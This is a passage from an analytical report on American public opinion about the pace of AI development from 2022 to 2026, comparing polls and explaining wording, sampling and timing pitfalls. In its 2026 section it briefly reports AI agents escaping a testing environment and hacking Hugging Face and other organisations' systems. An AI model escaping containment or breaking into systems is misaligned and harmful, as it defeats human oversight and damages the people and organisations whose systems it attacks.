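The date of the split is also uncertain. Few people read a company's announcement when it comes out, so someone interviewed on Friday evening may not have known about the pause. AP-NORC could leave out Friday and Saturday and compare Thursday with Sunday and Monday. With 400 people left on each side, the margin would grow to almost 9 points.

Many of those interviewed on Monday may not have heard the news either. Suppose a third had, and hearing it made them 9 points more likely to say "too fast". The whole group's figure would rise by only 3 points, too little for this sample to detect. Asking people whether they had heard of the pause would help, but comparing those who had with those who hadn't would raise the original problem again, because people who follow AI news differ from people who don't.

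Different kinds of people may also have answered on different days. People with jobs may have been more likely to answer at the weekend, and people who enjoy surveys may have answered on Thursday. Party balance matters too, because 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans in this poll said "too fast". If Democrats made up half of the partisans in the early group and only 40% in the late group, the share of partisans saying "too fast" would fall by about 2 points without anyone changing their mind. AP-NORC could correct for party balance, since it knows its panel members' politics from earlier surveys, but not for every difference between early and late respondents.

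Even a clear change in well-adjusted results wouldn't show that the pause caused it. OpenAI announced the pause because its agents got around its restrictions. Some people may have found the pause reassuring and the reason for it alarming, and the poll can't separate the two effects. Other company leaders were already calling for a slowdown, and President Trump was opposing one, so people may have changed their views before the announcement or in response to someone else. A survey that ended on Monday also doesn't measure what people thought in October.

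The split would be more convincing if AP-NORC also tried it on questions that the news shouldn't have affected. If approval of Trump's handling of an unrelated issue differed between the groups as much as views on AI did, the groups probably weren't comparable. AP-NORC could also split the sample at a false date. People interviewed on Sunday and Monday, both after the news had spread, should give similar answers.

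### Start dates, coincidences and brief jumps

Writers most often invent a trend by comparing two different questions, and almost as often by choosing the starting point after seeing the results. A writer who wants to show that worry fell by September can start with YouGov's 71% in early May. Starting with YouGov's 65% three weeks later makes the fall almost disappear, and starting with Pew's 63% in February turns it into a slight rise. All three comparisons are unsound because they mix pollsters, but showing only one also makes the result look far more certain than it is.

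The problem remains when the question never changes. Suppose a pollster runs eight monthly polls, each with a margin of error of 3.5 points, and opinion doesn't move. The highest of the eight will be about 2.5 points above the truth on average, by chance. Anyone who picks that month as the "before" figure will probably find a fall. The pollster can prevent this by naming the two dates to compare in advance, or by publishing the whole series.

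Writers also credit one event with a change that several events could have caused. Between two surveys four months apart, companies may release new models, a legislature may debate a bill and electricity bills may rise. Annenberg found that opposition to data centres grew between its two waves, but two waves alone can't establish why. To identify the cause, researchers need to compare opinion shortly before and after each event, or run an experiment that reminds only some respondents of a single event. The experiment measures only the effect of a reminder now, which may differ from the event's effect when it was news.

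People may react strongly to an event and then lose interest. Suppose 65% think AI is moving too fast before an accident, 73% the week after and 66% three months later. A pollster who stops after the second survey will report an 8-point rise, and one who runs only the first and third will conclude that the accident hardly mattered. Long fieldwork can also hide the jump. A 10-point rise that lasts one week adds only about 2 points to the result of a survey spread evenly over five weeks. Pollsters need to ask the same question at least once before the event, once soon after it and once several months later. Since nobody can predict when an accident will happen, they need to be asking the question already when it does.

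## Public opinion from ChatGPT to the end of 2025

No pollster appears to have been asking Americans regularly about the pace of AI when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For that event and the five later ones covered here, the best evidence usually comes from repeated questions about concern, worry or one particular policy. Americans became much more concerned about AI in 2023, but the polls can't show which event was responsible. No repeated question shows a clear jump after any of the later events.

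### ChatGPT's release

The best evidence of a change comes from Pew Research Center's question about the increased use of AI in daily life. The share of adults more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. The second survey had 11,201 respondents, so a 14-point rise is far too large to be sampling error. Pew's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) shows that respondents saw "more excited" and "more concerned" in random order, so the order of those answers can't explain the result.

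The December survey began about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, so it doesn't strictly measure opinion before the release, though most people can't have used the chatbot by then. In Pew's November 2021 survey, 37% were more concerned than excited, but that question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", as Pew notes under its later results. If the different wording had no effect, concern was flat in the year before ChatGPT and rose sharply in the eight months after it.

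Those eight months also included the release of GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement, and Pew didn't ask the question between those events. More frequent use of AI doesn't seem to explain the rise. The share of adults who told Pew that they interacted with AI at least several times a day fell from 28% in December 2022 to 22% in February 2024. News coverage may have mattered more than experience, although people don't always know when they are using AI.

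Comparisons with older polls also suggest growing unease, but they cover longer periods. In Monmouth University polls listed by AI Impacts, the share worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence rose from 44% in 2015 to 55% in January 2023, while the share expecting AI to do more harm than good barely changed (42% and 41%). Stevens Institute of Technology (2023) found that 38% of adults thought the positives of AI in everyday life outweighed the negatives, down from 48% in 2021.

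The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research group, also has a baseline from before ChatGPT. For its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, it questioned 1,232 American adults in November and December 2021 and a new sample of 1,169 between April and June 2023. The institute's *Public Opinion on AI Safety* reports significant rises in how threatened people felt by AI and in support for banning technologies related to AI sentience. Of the repeated questions, those about bans come closest to measuring views on how fast AI should advance, but someone could want to ban AI that has feelings and still want other AI to advance quickly.

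The AIMS result most relevant to pace is that 49% of 1,099 adults surveyed in 2023 thought AI development was too fast. AIMS has no 2021 figure to compare this with. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) describes the survey as a one-time supplement, but *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) counts it as one of two survey waves in 2023, so readers could easily assume that all the waves asked the same questions. The supplement also removed the word "sentient" from some questions it took from the main survey, so the answers to those can't be used to extend the main survey's trend either.

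The Sentience Institute ran a third wave of its survey in late 2024. It used two samples to see how much their answers differed, with 1,099 people from Ipsos and 1,510 from Prolific, an online platform popular with academic researchers. Differences between the Prolific answers and those from 2021 could be due to the change of panel rather than a change in public opinion.

There is little evidence from outside the United States. In early 2023 the AI governance research centre GovAI published partial results from a survey of the American and European publics. According to AI Impacts, 91% agreed that AI "requires careful management", up from 83% in 2018. According to the report's title, both publics increasingly agreed, but AI Impacts warns that the results may not be representative. The statement is also a poor measure of views on pace, because people who want AI to advance as fast as possible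 can still want careful management.

### The pause letter

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. A Public First survey dated three days earlier had found that 11% of Americans wanted to accelerate AI development, 33% wanted to slow it and 39% wanted to keep roughly the same pace. Repeating the question in April would have been a good test of the letter's effect, but no one appears to have done so. A later Public First survey found Americans about a fifth more likely than the year before to choose negative emotions about AI, but this does not measure how fast they wanted it to develop.

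AI Impacts lists two other questions that pollsters asked before and after the letter. Ipsos found that 64% of respondents in March and 63% in late April agreed that the government should act to prevent job losses from AI. YouGov asked whether AI that generates text was good or bad for society. Between January and May, the share saying "good" rose from 13% to 19%, and the share saying "bad" went from 36% to 34%. Neither question concerns pace, but if the letter had caused general alarm about AI, the answers to both might have shown it.

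After the letter, pollsters began asking about a pause. The table lists seven results from 2023 in rough order of date.

| Date | Pollster and question | Sample | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | YouGov, six-month pause, mentioning the letter | 20,810 | 69% |
| 11 April | YouGov, six-month pause, in a survey with some modified questions | 1,000 | 58% |
| 14 April | Rethink Priorities, pause on AI research, after messages for and against | 2,444 | 51% |
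| 1–5 June | YouGov, six-month pause | 2,000 | 56% |
| May–July | AIMS supplement, repeating YouGov's question of 3 April | 1,099 | 69% |
| 18–21 July | AI Policy Institute, legally enforced pause on advanced research | 1,001 | 49% |
| 27 August | YouGov, six-month pause | 1,000 | 58% |

Support hardly changes when the wording stays the same. YouGov's shorter question got 58%, 56% and 58% support over four and a half months. The question that mentioned the letter got 69% both times, even though a different organisation asked it the second time. Support seems to fall by 18 points in eleven days, recover by the summer and then collapse again only when the table's differently worded questions are compared.

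On 3 April, YouGov (2023) told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause and quoted their warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". It found 13% opposed and 18% unsure. Eight days later, 23% were opposed, while the share taking neither side was almost the same. About a tenth of the public therefore seems to have supported a pause when told that technology leaders wanted one and opposed it otherwise, though differences between the two samples may explain part of the shift.

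In the spring, the research organisation Rethink Priorities found the lowest support for a pause of the three pollsters, with 51% in favour and 25% opposed. It was the only one to give people an argument against a pause as well as one in favour, so its result is a better guide to how a pause might do in a public debate, where people would hear both sides. YouGov's shorter question is better for measuring change because YouGov repeated it.

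None of these polls can show how the letter affected opinion, because nobody had asked about a six-month pause before the letter proposed one.

### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by prominent AI researchers and company leaders, that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), a survey of 2,000 people that began two days later, found 56% support for a six-month pause, compared with 58% in April. Its margin of error was 2.6 points. The two surveys would probably have detected a jump of 6 or 7 points, so the statement doesn't seem to have produced a large immediate rise in support for slowing AI.

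Rethink Priorities also ran a survey in June, within days of the extinction statement, and found that 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. In April, 51% had supported a pause on AI research. The 8-point difference doesn't show growing support for slowing AI, because someone can think reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority and still oppose a pause.

Rethink Priorities asked one question in both surveys, about how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects. The share who worried at least a fair amount was 29% in April and 32% in June. The margin of error on that change is about 2.6 points before weighting, which usually widens it, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

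Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, asked voters in March and September whether they supported a federal agency to regulate AI. Both times, 62% supported it and 27% opposed it.

Fear of extinction may have grown a little. In YouGov's poll of 3 April, 46% were concerned that AI could end the human race, compared with 52% when the AIMS supplement repeated the question. The gap is larger than sampling error alone would explain, but the two organisations recruited their respondents differently. Pauketat and colleagues say that the supplement ran from May to July, while the Sentience Institute's summary gives June to July, so some of the answers may have come before the statement.

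Other polls could easily be misread as showing a much bigger change after the statement. In March, Public First asked about the risk of AI making humanity extinct in the next hundred years, and the median answer was 1%. In Rethink Priorities' June survey, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 15%. But Public First had people choose from six options, of which 1% was the third lowest. Most people have no settled estimate of the risk, so the options offered tend to influence their answers.

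Agreement with the statement itself was 55% in YouGov's June survey and 59% in Rethink Priorities', then 70% in the AI Policy Institute's July poll. These figures aren't evidence of a rising trend, because there is no second result from any of the three pollsters to compare. The July poll also covered voters, who may differ from other adults, and the institute asked about many AI dangers in the same survey.

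### Where 72% and 82% come from

The AI Policy Institute announced that July poll in August 2023. Its *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* reports that 72% of voters preferred slowing AI development and 8% preferred speeding it up. Vox repeated those figures. Humanist Perspectives' *AI's Moment is Here. Let's Get it Right* (2023) instead gave the institute's figures as 82% and 8%, which the institute's home page now gives too.

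The poll included two questions about pace, and AI Impacts lists the results of both. An unrelated question about technology executives also had a result of 82%.

| Question in the July 2023 poll | Cautious answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Go "slowly and deliberately" or "speed up development", after brief arguments | 82% | 8% |
| "Slow down the development and deployment" of AI, or develop and deploy it "more quickly" | 72% | 12% |
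| Technology executives "can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry" | 82% agree | 13% disagree |

The August announcement therefore appears to have combined the 72% from one question with the 8% from another. The correct pairs are 82% to 8% and 72% to 12%. A large majority favors slowing down in both cases, but confusing the two questions could mislead anyone who repeats the poll. If a pollster asked the "development and deployment" question today and got 72%, the result would be unchanged since 2023, but comparing it with the figure on the home page would suggest a 10-point fall.

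The 72% to 12% pair is the safer one to cite alone, because its question leaves out the flattering word "deliberately" and AI Impacts doesn't mention any arguments before the question.

### The OpenAI board dispute

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days after most employees threatened to leave. The dispute was more about control than pace, since it raised the question whether a nonprofit board could restrain the company it governed.

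In early September, two months before the dispute, the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,118 voters. *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reports that they supported having regulators represented on the boards of AI companies. AI Impacts adds that 23% wanted powerful models published and 47% did not. Repeating the questions in December would have shown whether the dispute made people want more outside control, but no such survey appears to exist.

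The institute did ask about pace both before and after the dispute. In January 2024, 77% chose going slowly and "deliberately", down from 82% the previous July, while support for speeding up stayed at 8%. Assuming voters were also shown the same arguments both times, the 5-point fall is slightly larger than the margin of error of about 3 points before weighting, and close to the margin after weighting. The dispute clearly didn't cause a surge of support for slowing AI. The fall may not mean much either, since six months of other AI news came between the two polls.

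### DeepSeek's model

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled leading American systems and that anyone could download. American technology shares fell sharply a week later, and politicians began asking whether the United States was losing its lead. An event like this could lead more people to favour faster AI development, as the threat of Chinese dominance did in the America's New Majority Project survey.

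The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,228 people on 19–21 January 2025 (*AIPI Toplines*, 2025). DeepSeek released R1 during the survey, but few Americans had heard of it yet, so the results make a good baseline. 25% were excited about the growth of AI, 25% were neutral and no more than about half were concerned. A second survey in February could have shown whether the news about DeepSeek made people more excited or more worried. It would also have needed a question about how fast AI should advance, since someone alarmed by a Chinese model might want America to move faster.

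Pew's polls before and after DeepSeek's success were ten months apart. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 51% in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025, so any effect DeepSeek had on these feelings was small or had faded by the summer. In a May 2025 Harris poll reported by Axios, 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly, but without an earlier reading of the same question, it is unclear whether that share had risen or fallen.

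### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The institute supported its case with the Bryson Gillette survey, in which 64% said that superhuman AI should never be developed or should wait until it was safe and controllable. Interviews ended on 5 October, before the statement came out, so it can't have influenced the answers. The survey is a useful baseline for later polls that use the same long description of superhuman AI.

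In the 2023 AIMS supplement, the Sentience Institute reports 63% support for banning AI that is smarter than humans. The similar figure of 64% in 2025 does not show that opinion stayed the same, because more than half of that 64% would have allowed development once it was safe.

The 63% also leaves out people with no opinion. Humanist Perspectives reports 57% support for the same ban and 64% support for regulation that slows AI development, compared with the Sentience Institute's 63% and 71%. Pauketat and colleagues say their agreement figures cover only respondents who had an opinion. If a tenth of the sample had none, 57% of all respondents would be 63% of those with an opinion, and 64% would be 71%, so the two sets of figures probably describe the same answers. Anyone repeating these questions should calculate the results both with and without the people who have no opinion.

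A Fox News poll in December 2025 found 80% support for careful AI development, but the question was new, so the result can't show how opinion changed after the statement.

### Three trends that disagree

Between 2023 and 2025, three series of polls on feelings towards AI moved in different directions. In Pew's polls, the share more concerned than excited stayed almost level, at 52%, 51% and 50%. In the AI Policy Institute's polls, concern fell from 62% in July 2023 to 58% in May 2024 and about 50% in January 2025. In Rethink Priorities' surveys, the share who worried at least a fair amount rose from 32% in June 2023 to 41% in a survey of 4,890 adults between July and September 2024.

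Rethink Priorities also calculated a probability of superiority, which compares all the answers, not just the share above a cutoff. A randomly chosen person from the 2024 survey has a 58% probability of being more worried than a randomly chosen person from the April 2023 survey, counting ties as half. The probability would be 50% if nothing had changed. Worry therefore increased modestly across the population, by more than sampling error can explain.

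The Pew and Rethink Priorities results are compatible because their questions measure different things. Pew asks which feeling is stronger, so someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 can become much more worried without changing their answer. Rethink Priorities asks how much people worry in their daily lives, which is closer to salience, or how much an issue matters to people relative to other issues. Salience was still low in 2024, when about six in ten worried only a little or not at all. In its August 2023 announcement, the AI Policy Institute also acknowledged that AI was less politically salient than other topics.

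The 12-point fall in concern in the AI Policy Institute's series is more likely to come from a change in its samples than from a real change in opinion. YouGov collected the 2023 answers, while the later surveys used other web panels, and the wording may also have changed. Pew used the same question and a probability panel throughout, and it found almost no fall over two years.

Opinion on the pace of AI probably became more cautious between 2023 and early 2026, although no repeated question proves it. Among people with an opinion, 60% said "too fast" in the 2023 AIMS supplement and 75% did in Pew's February 2026 survey. The panels and exact questions differ, but the answer options are so similar that wording is unlikely to explain the whole 15-point gap.

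The rise may also come partly from a change in what people picture when they hear "AI". In August 2023, 20% of YouGov's respondents thought first of robots and 10% of chatbots. By Pew's 2026 survey, chatbots were the most common answer.

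## Public opinion before and after the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped from a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, reports that agents from major technology companies also breached the sites of other businesses, research institutions and several government agencies. Even so, the share of Americans who told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly did not rise. It was 65% at the start of June and 63% in late July.

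In September, leaders of the companies building the most advanced models called for a slowdown, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and cancelled the October release of one of them, GPT-6.1 Astra. President Trump resisted a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage, and the main AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that calls for internal and external reviews. In November, the Republicans lost the midterm elections (PBS News, *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*, 2026). Pollsters asked Americans about AI throughout these months but seldom repeated a question.

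### Opinion soured before July

Fox News (2026) interviewed 1,005 registered voters on 23–26 January. According to RealClearPolling, 59% thought AI was moving too quickly, 33% at the right pace and 6% too slowly. The question was about the *use* of AI in the United States, so it measured views on adoption more than on pace.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone survey of 1,397 adults on 19–23 March. On pace, Quinnipiac asked only whether AI was developing faster than people had expected. It also repeated several questions from April 2025. Between the two surveys, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, and the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. Among people with jobs, the share concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%.

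The share of people expecting more harm than good rose by 11 points, partly because some people who had no opinion formed one. The share with no opinion fell by 7 points, and the share expecting more good than harm fell by 4. These changes happened at least three months before the break-in at Hugging Face became public.

Other polls moved in the same direction. In December 2025, Fox News found that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports that the share of respondents with negative views of AI in YouGov's polling rose from 34% to just over 50% in the three years to May 2026. In its poll of 9–11 May, YouGov (2026) found that 51% of people were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects on society and 25% were optimistic.

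Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of people who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. The survey, by Bentley University and Gallup, almost certainly measured opinion before the July disclosures, although its results came out the same month. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (August 2026). The text of Gallup's article doesn't give the interview dates, but Semafor was reporting the results by 29 July. To measure a reaction to the disclosures, Gallup would have had to interview people, weight their answers and publish an analysis within 13 days.

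The 39% is also about the same as in 2023, when Gallup recorded 40%. Opinion had improved for two years before it worsened again. Concern was therefore already rising when the incidents happened. Someone comparing 2025 with late 2026 could easily attribute to the incidents a change that had mostly happened by the spring.

The second wave of the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey ran from 16 June to 19 July, so at most its last four days of interviews followed Hugging Face's disclosure. It therefore also counts as a pre-incident poll, and the growth it found in opposition to data centres came too early to be a reaction to the agents.

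### The same question in June and July

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives the main results of the AP-NORC poll taken in late September. The table lists them with the other national poll results from 2026 on the pace of AI development. The last column is the percentage left after the three answers, mostly people who weren't sure or didn't answer.

| Interviews | Pollster | Sample | Subject of the question | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Remainder |
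|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23–26 January | Fox News | 1,005 registered voters | Use of AI | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% |
| 17–23 February | Pew Research Center | 5,119 adults | AI's advance | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| 9–11 May | YouGov | 1,549 adult citizens | AI development | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| 29 May–1 June | YouGov | 1,604 adult citizens | AI's advance | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| 25–27 July | YouGov | 1,559 adult citizens | AI's advance | 63% | 24% | 2% | 11% |
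| 24–28 September | AP-NORC (Labow) | 2,140 adults | AI development in the US | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

Only the two YouGov polls taken before and after the disclosures can fairly be compared. Both used the same panel and apparently asked the same question, since YouGov describes the answers in the same words and the remaining share of respondents is nearly the same. The early May poll had no "don't know" option, so the drop from its 71% doesn't indicate that concern fell.

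The two polls have margins of error of 3.5 and 3.3 points, so the margin for the change between them is √(3.5² + 3.3²), or 4.8 points. The fall of 2 points could easily be due to chance, and the true change probably lies between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. If the news had led another tenth of the country to say "too quickly", YouGov's polls would very likely have shown a rise.

A question about ethics allows a second, rougher comparison. Weimer (2026) reports in *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It* that three-quarters of Americans in the June poll considered AI incapable of making ethical decisions. In the July poll, 73% didn't trust AI to make them. The wording differs, but Weimer may have been paraphrasing the same question. Doubts about AI's ethics don't appear to have grown, although software breaking into another company's systems without being told to would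 seem a good reason to doubt them.

The July poll began nine days after Hugging Face's announcement and five days after OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, so many respondents may not have heard of either. The poll also came before the September calls for a slowdown, OpenAI's pause and the White House accord. No pollster appears to have asked the same question about the pace of AI before and after any of those events.

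AP-NORC's 64% in September is close to YouGov's figures for June and July, but a larger share of AP-NORC's respondents, almost all of them, chose one of the three answers. Among people who gave an opinion, 74% said "too quickly" to YouGov in June, 71% did in July and 65% said "too fast" to AP-NORC in September. The September figure is lower, probably because AP-NORC used a different panel and question. The comparison doesn't support the claim that concern about the pace of AI surged over the summer.

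### Polls taken in the autumn

CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, after company leaders began calling for a slowdown but before OpenAI's pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted it stopped completely. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI to be competitive, and to do so faster than China.

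A person can hold both views by assuming that America has a comfortable lead or that China would slow down too. Others may not have noticed the conflict, since CBS News didn't make them choose. In AP-NORC's poll a week later, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times. This suggests that safety matters more to the public, but people rated the two aims separately, and those who rated safety higher could still oppose a slowdown that put China ahead.

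ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos polled 2,545 adults from a probability panel on 9–13 October. In the poll, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, according to ABC's account of the results, published by The Pulse of NH as *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The results don't include a question on how fast AI should advance.

The difference between the Gallup and ABC results doesn't measure a change in opinion, because 52% of Gallup's respondents chose a middle answer, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, while the ABC poll left almost no one in the middle. Gallup's 39% for "more harm than good" is 18 points below the 57% in the ABC poll after the incidents, which would suggest that concern rose. But among Gallup's respondents who took a side, 81% said harm, and by that comparison concern fell by more than 20 points. People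 with mixed views about AI are evidently less negative when they have to choose than people who pick a side without being pushed.

Views on regulation are easier to compare, although the wording differs. In the summer Annenberg survey, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 22% said it had done about the right amount. In the October poll, two-thirds said it wasn't doing enough and 22% said it was doing about the right amount. Both surveys used probability panels. If the summer's events had created a large new demand for regulation, the October figures should have shown some of it.

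### Jobs, loss of control and concentration

The incidents might have changed what people fear about AI without changing how many are afraid. In the October poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65% for many jobs disappearing, 62% for people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, 54% for growing economic inequality and 33% for human extinction. Hacking is what the agents had done, so its first place is consistent with the news having had an effect.

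Hacking may have topped the list in June as well, but nobody appears to have put this list to the public before July. The question also doesn't separate an AI system that hacks on its own initiative from a criminal who uses AI to hack. In the September CBS poll, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, which is mainly what the incidents were about, but even more people worried that people would use the models to harm others.

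Jobs were a leading concern both before and after July. In the CBS News (2026) poll of 13–15 May, most younger and older Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Gallup found that 79% expected this, up from 73% a year earlier. In late September, AP-NORC found people about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that his first concern was job losses, including his own, and then brought up the film *The Terminator*, in which robots kill people.

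*Americans want to feel in control of AI*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes a poll that made voters choose which worried them more, AI disrupting the economy or AI escaping human control. They leaned towards the economy. Asking the same question in June and again in October would have shown whether the agents had led people to rank loss of control higher.

Two 2026 polls on extinction also used different wording, so the higher figure in the second may not show a rise in concern. In YouGov's June poll, 22% agreed that if anyone builds superintelligent AI, everyone on Earth will die. In October, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. The June statement, which YouGov took from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky without naming him, presented extinction as certain if superintelligent AI is built. Someone who thinks extinction is quite likely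 but not certain would have to reject that statement, but would be among the 33% in October.

The autumn polls barely covered the concentration of power. In both 2025 and spring 2026, YouGov found that 74% of respondents were concerned about AI concentrating power in technology companies. None of the CBS, AP-NORC or ABC results reported in September and October includes that question. ABC's item on economic inequality comes closest, but it concerns who gets the money, and one company could control AI systems even if the profits were shared evenly. CBS News found that people tended not to trust AI companies to manage the technology responsibly by themselves. This shows a wish for government involvement, but is little evidence of whether people would prefer a few AI companies or many.

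That gap matters because the year's events could have shifted views on concentration in either direction. After a break-in by one company's agents, people might conclude that a few firms have too much power, or that powerful AI is too dangerous to spread more widely.

### Party and age

Before and after July, majorities in both parties thought AI was moving too fast. The gap between the parties varied considerably from poll to poll.

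| View | Interviews | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is too fast (YouGov) | 9–11 May | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| AI is too fast (YouGov) | 29 May–1 June | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| AI is too fast (YouGov) | 25–27 July | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| AI is too fast (AP-NORC, Labow) | 24–28 September | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Too little regulation (Annenberg) | 17 February–20 March | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Too little regulation (Annenberg) | 16 June–19 July | 80% | 58% | 22 |
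| Not enough regulation (ABC/Post/Ipsos, The Pulse of NH) | 9–13 October | 80% | 54% | 26 |

The first four rows are weak evidence that the parties split after the incidents, with Republicans losing interest in a slowdown as Trump came out against one. The party gap grew by 7 points from June to July, but the margin of error on that change would be about 12 points if each YouGov poll included about 500 Republicans and 500 Democrats and the design effect was 2. Support for a slowdown fell by 10 points among Republicans, slightly more than the margin of about 8.5 for that change. But when a pollster reports three party groups, there is roughly a one in seven chance that at least one of them will appear to move by more than its margin through luck.

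The 22-point gap in September is too wide to be chance, but it comes from a different pollster. The last three rows show equally wide gaps on regulation, which already existed in the winter and had barely changed by October. Republicans may have grown less worried about pace specifically, or AP-NORC might have found a wider gap than YouGov in earlier polls too. CBS News, which used YouGov for its September poll, reported that views on AI didn't closely follow age or party.

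Even a gap of about 20 points is modest for American politics. In its winter survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That was the smallest gap of the eight, and AI regulation also had the most people saying the two would have done about the same.

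Americans began to slightly prefer Democrats on AI. In April they were about evenly split in the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll over which party they trusted more to handle it, and in October Democrats led by 26% to 19%. About half trusted neither party both times. The two polls were taken on either side of July, but Trump's overall approval had also fallen to a record low in the same pollsters' surveys, so Republicans may simply have been losing trust on every issue. Only 30% of Americans approved of Trump's handling of AI. Among Republicans who don't consider themselves part of his MAGA movement, 49% approved and 50% disapproved.

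The answers a poll offers affect results on which party would handle AI better as much as they affect results on pace. In an April Fox News poll described by Balara, 51% said Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said Republicans would, with very few taking neither side. When AP-NORC let people say they trusted neither party, 39% did. Fox's figures therefore make voters look split between the two parties even though many trusted neither.

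The age pattern reversed between two of the polls. In YouGov's poll of early May, 79% of people aged 65 and over said AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of those under 30. In AP-NORC's September poll, 70% of people under 30 said so, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over. (Pointer describes the people who gave this answer in September as thinking AI should be slowed, but AP-NORC asked only whether it was developing too fast.) Taken alone, these two polls could suggest that the incidents alarmed younger people and reassured older ones.

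Other surveys found young adults unusually negative well before July. In Annenberg's winter survey, 53% of adults under 30 expected AI's effect on the country to be negative, against 32% of those aged 65 and over. In Gallup's survey, the share of adults under 30 who said AI does more harm than good had risen from 36% to 47% in a year, more than in any other age group. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) also found that younger adults' views on AI and its speed leaned negative in February. So young people's answers in AP-NORC's poll aren't surprising. The drop among older people is harder to explain. A difference between the two panels or questions is more plausible than a real fall of 19 points in four months.

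### How much AI mattered to voters

PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters in the elections named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That left about three in ten for all other issues combined, including AI.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in its exit polls, though not the most important issue. This seems to give AI much more weight than the previous result, but the two are compatible because a voter can have several major factors and only one top issue. Questions about "major factors" nearly always make an issue look more important.

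Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who was elected governor of Texas, both made data centres a central part of their campaigns. CBS News says that opposition to data centres benefited Democratic candidates, because most people who opposed a local data centre voted Democratic. But many of those people may have voted Democratic anyway, since Democrats were more likely to oppose data centres. Most Republicans in the exit polls also opposed having one nearby, but they still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

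People may oppose a data centre for reasons other than wanting slower AI. In a Quinnipiac poll in March, 72% of opponents cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. In the Annenberg survey, the share expecting AI to harm the country fell from 42% in winter to 39% in summer, while opposition to data centres grew. However, voters in the exit polls who thought AI would do more harm than good were more likely to oppose a local data centre.

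Opposition to data centres doesn't clearly show an effect of the July incidents either. ABC's October poll found 72% against building one in their own community, compared with 65% in Quinnipiac's March poll and 60% in YouGov's June poll. The increase may only reflect fewer people being undecided. In each of the earlier polls, 24% supported a local data centre, so opposition among people who took a side was already 73% in March and 71% in June. Nearly all of ABC's respondents took a side on new data centres nationally, and if they did the same on local ones, opposition among those who took a side was about the same in all three polls.

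Attention to AI wasn't growing just before the incidents. The share of Annenberg's respondents who had heard a great deal about AI was 27% in the winter and 23% in the summer. A third poll would show whether the break-ins and the warnings from company leaders reached people who hadn't been following the subject. If they didn't, that would help explain why opinion stayed where it was.

### Why the total may have stayed level

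Part of the explanation is that concern was already so high that it had little room to rise. In June, 65% of respondents told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly, which was the most worried answer available. A person who was mildly uneasy in June and frightened in July would have given the same answer both times.

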